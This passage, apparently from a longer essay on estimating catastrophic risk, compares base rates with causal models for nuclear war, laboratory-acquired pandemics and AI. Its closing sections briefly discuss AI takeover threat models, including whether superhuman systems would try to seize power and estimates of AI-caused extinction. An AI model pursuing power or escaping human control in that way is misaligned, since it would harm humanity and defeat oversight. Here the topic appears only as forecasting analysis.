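Warning events help much less when the two sides agree on how often they happen but disagree about how likely each one is to end in catastrophe. Suppose both expect one every five years, but the worried forecaster thinks 1 in 20 will end in catastrophe and the sceptic thinks 1 in 2,000 will. Each harmless event shifts the odds towards the sceptic by only about 5%. A tenfold shift would take about 45 of them, or some 230 years, which is no faster than counting years without a catastrophe. To learn faster, the two sides would have to examine each incident to see how many safeguards failed before one worked.

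## How near misses are counted in estimates of nuclear war

Among catastrophes that have never happened, nuclear war probably has the most evidence for estimating risk from both base rates and causal mechanisms. Historians have almost two centuries of data on wars between states, and for part of the Cold War the US military released figures on its false alarms of missile attack.

### Whether the long peace is a trend

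Wars between great powers, and between rich countries, have become very rare since 1945. The historian John Gaddis called this the *long peace*. If it reflects a lasting change, the crises that could lead to nuclear war should be rarer too. The long peace is much weaker evidence about the coming decades if it is the result of luck.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Fooled by Belligerence*, gives several reasons to think the change is real. Wars of conquest have almost disappeared, conscription and military spending have fallen as a share of national life, and rich countries no longer seriously consider attacking each other. Scholars had pointed out many of these changes more than thirty years earlier, so nobody picked them afterwards to explain a lucky run. Pinker does not predict that the peace will last, and accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has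 become more destructive. (Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since weakened the point about conquest.)

Pinker's critics looked at dates and death tolls instead. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years and found that those killing at least five million people came 93 years apart on average. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, sixty years without one should happen about half the time. They conclude that the data do not show whether there has been a change, although elsewhere they write as if they had refuted the claim of a decline.

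Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested the idea more directly, using 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Clauset classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as "large". Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the drop, Clauset kept the starting dates, gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list, and repeated this many times. Although these simulated histories have no trend, about 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

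That 62% makes the long peace look more ordinary than it is, because it includes quiet stretches anywhere in the 181 years. People who think nuclear weapons keep the peace have an independent reason to focus on the years after 1945. At the average rate for the whole period, we would expect about 8.5 large wars to begin in 64 years. The chance of five or fewer is roughly 15%, which is too high to rule out luck.

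Clauset estimated in 2018 that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even with no large wars after 2003, it would reach significance only a few decades sooner. In an interview for Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller put the wait at 70 to 75 years, but only for wars on the scale of the two world wars. He found no long-term decline in war by any measure. The Mershon Center at Ohio State University reports that he estimated a 13% chance of a war in the next century that kills more than 1% of humanity in battle.

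A pattern can be evidence without being statistically significant, though. Five large wars after 1940 are more than five times as probable if the rate halved from its 1823–1939 level as if it stayed the same. But ten of the nineteen earlier wars began between 1914 and 1939. Compared with 1823–1913, when nine large wars began in 91 years, the same five wars count slightly against a halving. Whether they are evidence of a halving therefore depends on which earlier period a forecaster treats as normal.

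Whether wars appear to have declined also depends on the units. Clauset used total deaths, and objects that dividing by world population assumes that a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population grew. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, prefer deaths per head, which is the right unit for the chance that a random person will die in a war. *Decline of war or end of positive check? (2020)* finds no evidence of a decline in the unadjusted sizes of wars. But Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used methods designed for uneven data and found changes around 1910 and 1950, regardless of how they presented the figures.

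Pinker, the optimist, relies mostly on causes in this dispute, while the people who doubt the decline rely on the record, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Clauset accepts that there is good evidence for causes of peace such as trade and alliances, but points out that alliances can unravel and democracies can become autocracies. Nuclear forecasters can't yet tell from the record which causes are stronger, so they can't use it to judge whether a dangerous crisis is less likely now than it was in 1962.

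### From false alarms to a launch

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman recommends analysing nuclear war step by step, as engineers do with reactors and spacecraft, but concedes that the approach is hard to apply to deterrence.

In 2008 Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, estimated that deterrence between the United States and Russia fails at a rate of about 1% a year. One input was how often dangerous crises occur. Counting only the Cuban missile crisis gives one in fifty years, or 2% a year, and counting three possible cases gives 6%. There is no comparable record of how often such crises lead to war. At the 2% rate, half of the crises would have to end in nuclear war to account for the whole 1%. If only one in ten did, they would contribute 0.2% a year, and the other 0.8% would have to come from other sources.

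Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, considered a narrower event, in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They built a fault tree around the three stages of the American warning system. In the first, one type of sensor, such as a satellite that detects hot exhaust, picks up a possible launch, and its operators investigate. If a second type, usually radar, seems to confirm it, a conference assesses the threat. If that conference is confident enough, the president has to decide whether to launch before the missiles arrive. The decision time can be up to half an hour for land-based missiles, or almost nothing for missiles from a nearby submarine.

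Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian system works in much the same way. Most of their inputs came from counting past events:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's counts of past crises |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| First-stage false alarms | 43 to 255 a year in each country | US figures for 1977–1983 |
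| Second-stage false alarms | None or two a year in each country | US figures for 1977–1983 |
| Chance that a second-stage alarm reaches the third stage | Falls as harmless alarms accumulate | The flat prior behind Laplace's rule |
| Chance that a leader then launches | Falls as harmless alarms accumulate | The same prior |

The model also included nuclear terrorism that one country might mistake for an attack by the other, but this added little to the risk. Each of the model's 10,000 runs used a newly drawn value for every uncertain input. The average risk was about 2% a year and the median 0.9%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%.

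Crises take up less than 0.2% of the time in this model but account for about half of the average risk. Barrett and colleagues assume that during a crisis, when people already expect an attack, a signal from one type of sensor might be enough to convince them. At an average of 143 first-stage alarms a year, each country would have about eight during a three-week crisis.

The model's results are less certain than they may look. The top of the main range is 350 times the bottom, and the historical record can't narrow it much. Barrett and colleagues counted 37 years without such a war, which rules out only rates above about 8% a year. Even at 2% a year, there would be a 47% chance of going 37 years without one. Their median is close to Hellman's 1%, but this is weak confirmation, because they used his crisis rate and his figure, unlike theirs, covers every route to a US–Russian nuclear war.

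Still, the fault tree can help people decide what to change, which a count of years without nuclear war can't do. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check a warning, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. That result depends on the model being roughly right about decision times, but people can investigate those without waiting for a war.

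### Two readings of a Norwegian rocket

In January 1995 Russia's early-warning system detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. It resembled a submarine-launched Trident missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who did not order a launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of no other case of an attack warning leading an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response.

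Someone worried about nuclear war can take this incident as evidence that little prevented a launch. A harmless rocket had passed every check except the last when relations between the two countries were fairly good, and a leader who already feared an attack might have decided differently. Someone less worried can conclude that the safeguards work, because even an alarm of the most serious kind did not lead to a launch.

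Both readings are partly right. The yearly risk is the number of such alarms per year multiplied by the chance that each leads to a launch. The rocket is a reason to raise the estimated number of alarms and lower the estimated chance that each leads to a launch.

Suppose historians know of some number of nuclear alarms over fifty years, none of which led to a launch. One forecaster applies Laplace's rule to this record to estimate the chance that an alarm leads to a launch. Another has studied how leaders behave and is sure that the chance is one in twenty.

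| Harmless alarms in 50 years | Chance that the next leads to a launch, by Laplace's rule | Yearly risk by Laplace's rule | Yearly risk if the chance is fixed at 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 1.7% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 102 | 2.0% | 10% |

The first forecaster's estimate of the risk only triples when the number of alarms rises a hundredfold. It levels off at 2% a year, almost exactly what Laplace's rule gives for fifty quiet years with no information about alarms (1 in 52, or 1.9%). So simply counting near misses may add very little to the record of quiet years. The second forecaster's estimate rises in proportion to the number of alarms, but that forecaster can't stay sure for ever of the chance that an alarm leads to a launch. If that chance were one in twenty, the probability of a hundred harmless alarms in a row would be only about 0.6%.

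The model by Barrett and colleagues has the same feature. When they assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell proportionally less than the number of alarms, because fewer harmless alarms also meant less evidence that alarms are harmless.

Researchers could choose between the readings by comparing the time officers took to identify each alarm as false with the time they had left. They could also check whether the officers stopped the alarm by following the procedure or by departing from it. This matters because a procedure that worked once will probably work again, but a different officer might not share the hunch that led a colleague to depart from it.

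A complete series of alarms would help too, because a fall in serious alarms after each repair would support the view that the safeguards are improving, while a continuing run of them from new faults would support the worried view. From 1977 to 1983 the American system recorded 999 first-stage alarms, of which six went to the second stage and none to the third. But NORAD, the US–Canadian command that handles the warnings, stopped releasing these figures in the mid-1980s, and there is no similar public series for Russia. RAND, an American research organisation, has noted that the United States seems to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

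Even complete records would provide little evidence about the last step, because so few leaders have ever faced it. Exercises with real officials could provide some, although people may behave differently when they know an alarm is a drill.

### What forecasters make of the evidence

Superforecasters and nuclear experts gave fairly similar forecasts in the XPT, the 2022 tournament. Williams, Karger and colleagues later surveyed a much larger group of 110 experts, along with 41 superforecasters, for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). They used a lower threshold of at least ten million deaths within five years, little more than a thousandth of humanity. The table gives the median forecasts.

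| Outcome | Study | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | XPT | 4% | 8% |
| Human extinction, by 2100 | XPT | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| At least ten million people killed, by 2045 | Williams and colleagues | 1% | 5% |

(The XPT counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.)

The Forecasting Research Institute has summarised the reasons that the tournament's participants had to write down. Many started from a base rate of zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they treated the two bombings as one. Some excluded both bombings because they happened during a world war. One team noted that such choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters with higher estimates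 tended to give more weight to the near misses of the Cold War, but one team thought any adjustment for them would be "very subjective".

The participants also disagreed about *nuclear winter*, the possibility that soot from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophe this way, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Nobody has been able to test the models, and some forecasters suspected that the scientists who built them wanted to promote arms control. Those who doubted that humanity would die out pointed to people in remote places and to the southern hemisphere, where they expected fewer attacks.

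The 2024 survey is a reason for caution about small differences between these medians. Its superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear war would kill ten million people by 2045. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance that it would kill a tenth of humanity, about eighty times as many people, by 2050. A war that kills a tenth of humanity also kills ten million people, so the smaller death toll should be at least as likely over the same period, and the five extra years can't explain the gap. The participants and the world situation had changed, but it is hard to believe that the risk had fallen so far. The forecasts make more sense as rough guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

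The survey was more useful on what might change the risk. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Experts and superforecasters largely agreed about remedies. Experts thought a package of six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would cut the risk by 50%, and superforecasters thought it would cut the risk by 42%.

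A median can hide wide disagreement within a group. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 nuclear specialists, country specialists, forecasters and others estimated how far imagined crises in 2029 would escalate. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and could end with a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis involving China, the highest estimate of the probability of such an attack was about 9%, and the lowest was effectively zero, twenty orders of magnitude smaller.

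Part of the spread comes from multiplying the estimates for successive steps, since a tenfold disagreement about each of five steps becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the outcome. The participants also disagreed about which route to all-out war was most likely, though most were confident in their own answer. Their estimates were unrelated to their expertise, so a divide between forecasters and specialists does not explain the disagreement.

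### Why the two groups are closer than on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute found less disagreement about nuclear risk than about AI risk in the XPT. One likely reason is that base-rate and causal estimates of nuclear risk start from much of the same data. A forecaster who counts the years without nuclear use gets a risk of use of around 1% a year, and one who builds a fault tree uses counts of crises and false alarms as inputs. The two estimates are of different events, but neither forecaster has reason to start close to zero.

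People who estimate the risk of nuclear war agree about more of the mechanism than people who estimate the risk from AI. They accept that nuclear weapons exist and work, and that governments have plans for using them. For AI, people disagree about whether systems capable of taking power will exist, whether they would try to take it, and whether anyone could stop them.

Two groups can agree because they share evidence and still both be wrong. If the world was lucky to avoid nuclear war after 1945, forecasters who start from that record may all be too optimistic. In the XPT, the medians of the experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of two on catastrophe but by more than seven on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict. Forecasters can count past crises and false alarms when they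 estimate the chance of conflict, but they have no past nuclear winters to count.

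## Pandemics and laboratory accidents, where the record can be the more alarming guide

Only two events on Steinhardt's list, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, killed at least a tenth of humanity, and both were epidemics. People who start from the historical record therefore have good reason to worry about disease. Some of the lowest estimates of biological risk have come from people who reason about mechanisms instead.

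### What past epidemics imply

Those two epidemics imply a rate of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 7.5% by 2100. In the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that a natural pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave 0.85%. Both groups evidently thought the record overstates today's danger at least sevenfold.

The organisers did not ask for written reasons for those forecasts, because they worried that discussing the deadliest pathogens might spread dangerous ideas. Participants did explain their forecasts of a smaller disaster, in which a pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the teams found base rates of 0.1% to 0.5% a year, most often 0.3% to 0.35%. The most common rates imply a 20–24% chance by 2100. For natural pathogens,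 the superforecasters' median was 3.63%, or about 0.05% a year, which is roughly a seventh of the usual base rate. The biorisk experts' median was 8.14%.

The base rates varied because old death tolls are unreliable and teams counted from different dates. The 1918 flu pandemic killed more than 50 million people, nearly 3% of the world's population. A forecaster who counts from 1900 finds one pandemic of this size in about 120 years, or 0.8% a year. One who counts from 1920 finds none, because even COVID-19 killed well under 1% of humanity.

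*Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises an estimate that outbreaks since 1918 have killed an average of 3.3 million people a year, after scaling for population. The estimate includes the 1918 flu, which raises the average almost tenfold, and the critics object that this flu struck before doctors had antibiotics. This is a fair point about causes, but a few events account for most epidemic deaths, so almost any record looks mild if the worst event is left out.

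Counting smaller pandemics gives more data, but their recorded rate has changed over time. *Pandemic Risk Management for Public Health Care Schemes* finds an average of about two per century in earlier times and four per century over the past 300 years. Travel and crowded cities may have made pandemics more common, or people may just have kept better records.

Most XPT forecasters put the risk below the base rate because of vaccines, antibiotics, disease surveillance and better general health. One team added that many of the worst epidemics, such as smallpox in the Americas, struck people with no previous exposure to the disease. In a connected world, most existing diseases have already spread, so mass death would probably require a new one. Other factors, including air travel, ageing populations and changes in land use, suggested a higher risk. Williams notes that the teams often didn't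 say how they had weighed the opposing factors.

A sevenfold reduction is therefore a judgement about mechanisms, which in this case are more reassuring than the historical record. The judgement is plausible, but COVID-19 is a reason not to rely on it too heavily, because the pandemic killed many millions of people even though scientists had vaccines within a year.

### One set of accident reports, two estimates

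The usual pattern reversed most clearly in a dispute about flu research. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous in mammals.

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and gave a rough calculation of the risk. Staff in US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had caught four infections at work over a combined 2,044 years of laboratory operation, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In models of how flu spreads, the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01%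 to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work.

Records from a US government institute gave a higher figure. Its staff had caught three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one a year for every 100 full-time workers. That rate implies a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per full-time worker per year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of the world's population, as past flu pandemics had, and kill 1–60% of those infected. Using the laboratory-year figures, they calculated an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. They acknowledged that the best laboratories might be safer than these figures implied and that a virus adapted to ferrets might not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years also included laboratories at other safety levels, so the true infection rate at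 level 3 could be higher.

The infection rate is the only part of this calculation that comes from the record of laboratory accidents. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, which presents one of the models of spread, notes that US laboratories at all biosafety levels reported 11 infections from 2004 to 2010 and that none spread to anyone else. Laplace's rule still gives the next infection about an 8% chance of spreading, but none of the 11 involved a virus, so they are a poor guide to flu.

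Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same US reports but argued that they ignored the precautions at Erasmus. Staff there handled the virus only through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets. They worked in pairs when handling animals, had vaccinations against the strain, and would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after an exposure. Fouchier estimated how much each precaution reduced the risk and multiplied:

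| Step | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viral infections in the US record, per worker-year | | Below 1 in 70,000 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 0.1 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination | 0.35 | 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 0.2 | 1 in 10 million |
| Ten workers | 10 | 1 in 1 million per laboratory-year |
| Chance that an infection spreads, as in the critics' estimate | | 5% to 60% |
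| Treated workers give off less virus | 0.01 | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Quarantine | 0.01 | 0.0005% to 0.006% |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 0.5 | 0.00025% to 0.003% |

Multiplying the chance of an infection by the chance that it spreads gives at most one such escape every 33 billion years. The two sides' estimates differed by a factor of more than 30 million, whereas the medians in the 2023 study of AI risk differed by a factor of less than 200.

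### Why the safeguards may not multiply

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's argument. Finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not show that the rate is below 1 in 2,044. By the rule of three, it could be as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, not much lower than their original 0.2%. The upper limit should be higher still, because many of those laboratory-years did not involve viruses at level 3.

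They also called the factors of ten and a hundred arbitrary. They said clinical studies suggested that drugs and vaccines would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred. Many workers in the US record had probably already received vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing the rate again for those precautions counted the same protection twice.

Their best objection is that one mistake can defeat several safeguards together, as when a flood cuts off a hospital's mains power and disables its backup generator. In three incidents that became public in 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they wrongly thought it was safe. After such a mistake, the first laboratory's airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff don't protect people in the laboratory that receives the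 material, and no one is quarantined if the exposure goes unnoticed.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone takes live virus out by mistake and infects a person elsewhere, and a 5% chance that the infection then spreads. The risk from this route alone would be 1 in 200,000 a year, over 150,000 times Fouchier's total.

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument and applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years. This gave a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. With a 10% chance that an infection would start a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did, the expected toll was about 4,200 deaths. The infection rate in the US record would have given a 45% chance of at least one infection.

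Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, answered that only a little over a handful of laboratories did such work, and that Klotz had given no reason for the 10% chance of spread. With Fouchier's figure of about 1 in 100,000, the expected toll in Klotz's example falls from 4,200 to less than one. So people who agree on the infection rate can still differ by a factor of 10,000 on the expected toll.

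Fouchier conceded that the tenfold reduction for better facilities needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out. He still thought that historical data were a poor guide to a laboratory with precautions like those at Erasmus.

The US government commissioned an assessment from the firm Gryphon Scientific. The firm put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). If about 15 laboratories shared that risk equally, each would be 15 to 75 times safer than Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, but at least 500,000 times more dangerous than Fouchier estimated.

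Fouchier was probably right that the record overstates the risk from a very careful laboratory. But estimates based on the record were off by far less than estimates based on the list of safeguards. The record also has gaps that would make it understate the risk. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists three SARS outbreaks in 2003 and 2004 that began in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, none of which appears in the American figures. The US government ended the funding pause in December 2017, after setting up a new oversight system.

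### Deliberate misuse

The record is much less useful for deliberate attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed anyone. They also list 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used or may have used biological weapons. The worst confirmed case, a Japanese attack on China, killed an estimated 30,000 people.

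Millett and Snyder-Beattie used several methods to estimate the yearly risk of extinction from biotechnology. A survey at a 2008 conference had given a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, or about 0.02% a year. Extrapolating from the death tolls of past terrorist attacks gave about 1.4 in a million. A third method, which used Gryphon's laboratory estimate and assumed that one pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, gave as little as 1.6 in 100 million. The highest estimate is more than 10,000 times the lowest. As elsewhere, extrapolation gave lower estimates than expert judgement.

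The XPT participants were also furthest apart where there was least history to go on:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10%, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction, by 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction, by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
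| Expected laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people, by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Expected biological attacks that kill more than 1,000 people, by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Expected biological attacks that kill more than 100,000 people, by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |

(The forecasts of laboratory escapes are for an expected number because the origin of an outbreak may stay uncertain, as with COVID-19. A 30% chance that a pathogen escaped from a laboratory counts as 0.3 escapes.)

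Forecasters with low estimates argued that biological weapons are hard to make and aim, and that states and terrorists have easier ways to kill people. Those with higher estimates expected technology to put such weapons within reach of more people, and several thought creating a dangerous pathogen would be easier than defending against one. Both groups were arguing about mechanisms. Most teams found no past attack on the scale the questions asked about, except state attacks that killed at least a thousand people.

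The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave an engineered pathogen a 1% chance of killing everyone by 2100, but their median forecast was that no attack would kill even 100,000 people by 2050. Williams suggests they may not have connected their overall estimates to particular ways it could happen, or may have been thinking of one the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. They may also have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

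### When AI passed the virology test

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

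Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI passes the test, can consistently give AI at most a 20% chance (0.3 divided by 1.5) of passing in time. After o3's result, a consistent forecaster should have moved to about 1.5%, unless they had also learned something reassuring, for example that the test was easier for AI than they had expected and so a weaker sign of danger.

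The experts also thought precautions would help. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live flu virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) combines past cases with a chain of causal steps to estimate the chance that a lone attacker or very small group would cause an epidemic. The estimate is 0.15% a year without further help from AI, and 1.0% if AI could capably coach attackers through both the laboratory work and the planning, with no new safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. The agreement is encouraging, but the reviewers were responding to Righetti's model rather than building their own, and Righetti's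 range for the higher figure is wide, from 0.15% to 13%.

Forecasters then erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how well novices would do in a laboratory trial. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks in molecular biology. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the predictions of 77 forecasters. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people and four people. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 16% for the AI group, and virologists did worst, predicting 40%.

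After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and estimates for several hypothetical future results were closer together than before. The trial had too few successes to rule out a small benefit from AI, and newer models have since overtaken the mid-2025 ones it tested. The forecasters said their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without.

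Forecasters had thus underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. Frequent updates would make it easier to account for such surprises. The AI forecasters that Harford discusses, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), now update their estimates of biological risk every week. They also estimate how risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

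### Which evidence each side trusts

Superforecasters gave slightly higher estimates than experts for a natural catastrophe, for laboratory escapes and for the largest attacks before 2050, which suggests they were not simply more optimistic about biological risk. The hundredfold gap is on extinction from an engineered pathogen, which has no past cases. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, so the small differences may be due to chance. As Williams explains, the Forecasting Research Institute also thinks these experts were probably more worried than most people in their field, which may account for part of the large gap.

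The flu dispute is better evidence that a person's method does not determine how worried they are. Fouchier set aside the accident record because Erasmus had better safeguards than other laboratories. Many people who worry about AI set aside the safe record of earlier technologies because they think AI works differently. Both argue that a causal difference makes past cases a poor guide, but Fouchier concluded that the danger was negligible, while those who worry about AI conclude that it is severe. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on the record of laboratory accidents and were alarmed, whereas sceptics about AI risk rely on the record of earlier technologies and are not worried.

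People may also choose whichever method supports what they already think. Fouchier had a stake in the research continuing, and Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted it to stop. A fair test is to ask anyone who sets the record aside how much the causal difference should change the estimate and what evidence supports a change of that size. Fouchier had clinical data on how vaccines and drugs affect infection, but he only assumed the tenfold reduction from better facilities.

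## Which precedents apply to artificial intelligence

Sceptics about AI risk usually compare AI with earlier technologies such as electricity, which people adopted over decades and learned to use fairly safely. People who worry about it more often compare AI with the arrival of humans, which was a disaster for many less intelligent species. Each side can give a causal reason for its choice. Companies build and sell AI as they do electric motors, but an AI system that makes its own plans also resembles a rival species in some ways.

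### Electricity and the arrival of humans

Electricity is a good precedent for how slowly a new technology changes an economy. American factory owners took about forty years after the first power stations opened to redesign their buildings around electric motors and get most of the benefit. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects people to take a long time to make full use of AI too, although he is very worried about it. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that if developers stopped training new models, people would still be getting better at using the existing ones ten years later.

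Irving fears a superhuman system acting on its own, and such a system might not have to wait for businesses to reorganise. A sceptic could answer that AI can do much less damage until people have connected it to banks, power grids and armies, which also takes time. Even so, slow adoption is better evidence about how soon AI will transform most workplaces than about whether people could keep control of it.

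Some people worried about AI take their precedents from its own history. In *The Problem*, which sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that once computers reach human ability at a task, they rarely stay near it for long. The institute wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. At the board game Go, AI went within about a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one to the best. This is a good reason not to expect progress to level off at human ability, at least on tasks where a computer can score every attempt. Computers can't do this for many important tasks, and Irving's biggest uncertainty about timing is whether AI will stay much weaker at tasks that need judgement. The precedent also can't show whether a superhuman system would harm anyone.

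Superforecasters and AI experts don't seem to disagree much about how large AI's effects will be. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts. In April and May 2026, the panel and a group of superforecasters compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of past technologies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts gave an average probability of 35% to an impact like electricity's, 24% to one like agriculture's and 11% to one like the rise of humans. The superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. People can agree on these forecasts and still disagree about the risk, because the scale measures how much a technology changes society and doesn't measure who gets hurt.

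### A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected many precedents and worked out what each implied about superhuman AI. His estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the reference classes. He wrote the document no earlier than March 2023, since it cites a paper from that month.

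| Reference class | What he measured | Lowest and highest figures | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everyone | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
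| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The choice of reference class matters most. The average for species is more than a thousand times the average for known threats. Freitas-Groff notes that the more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

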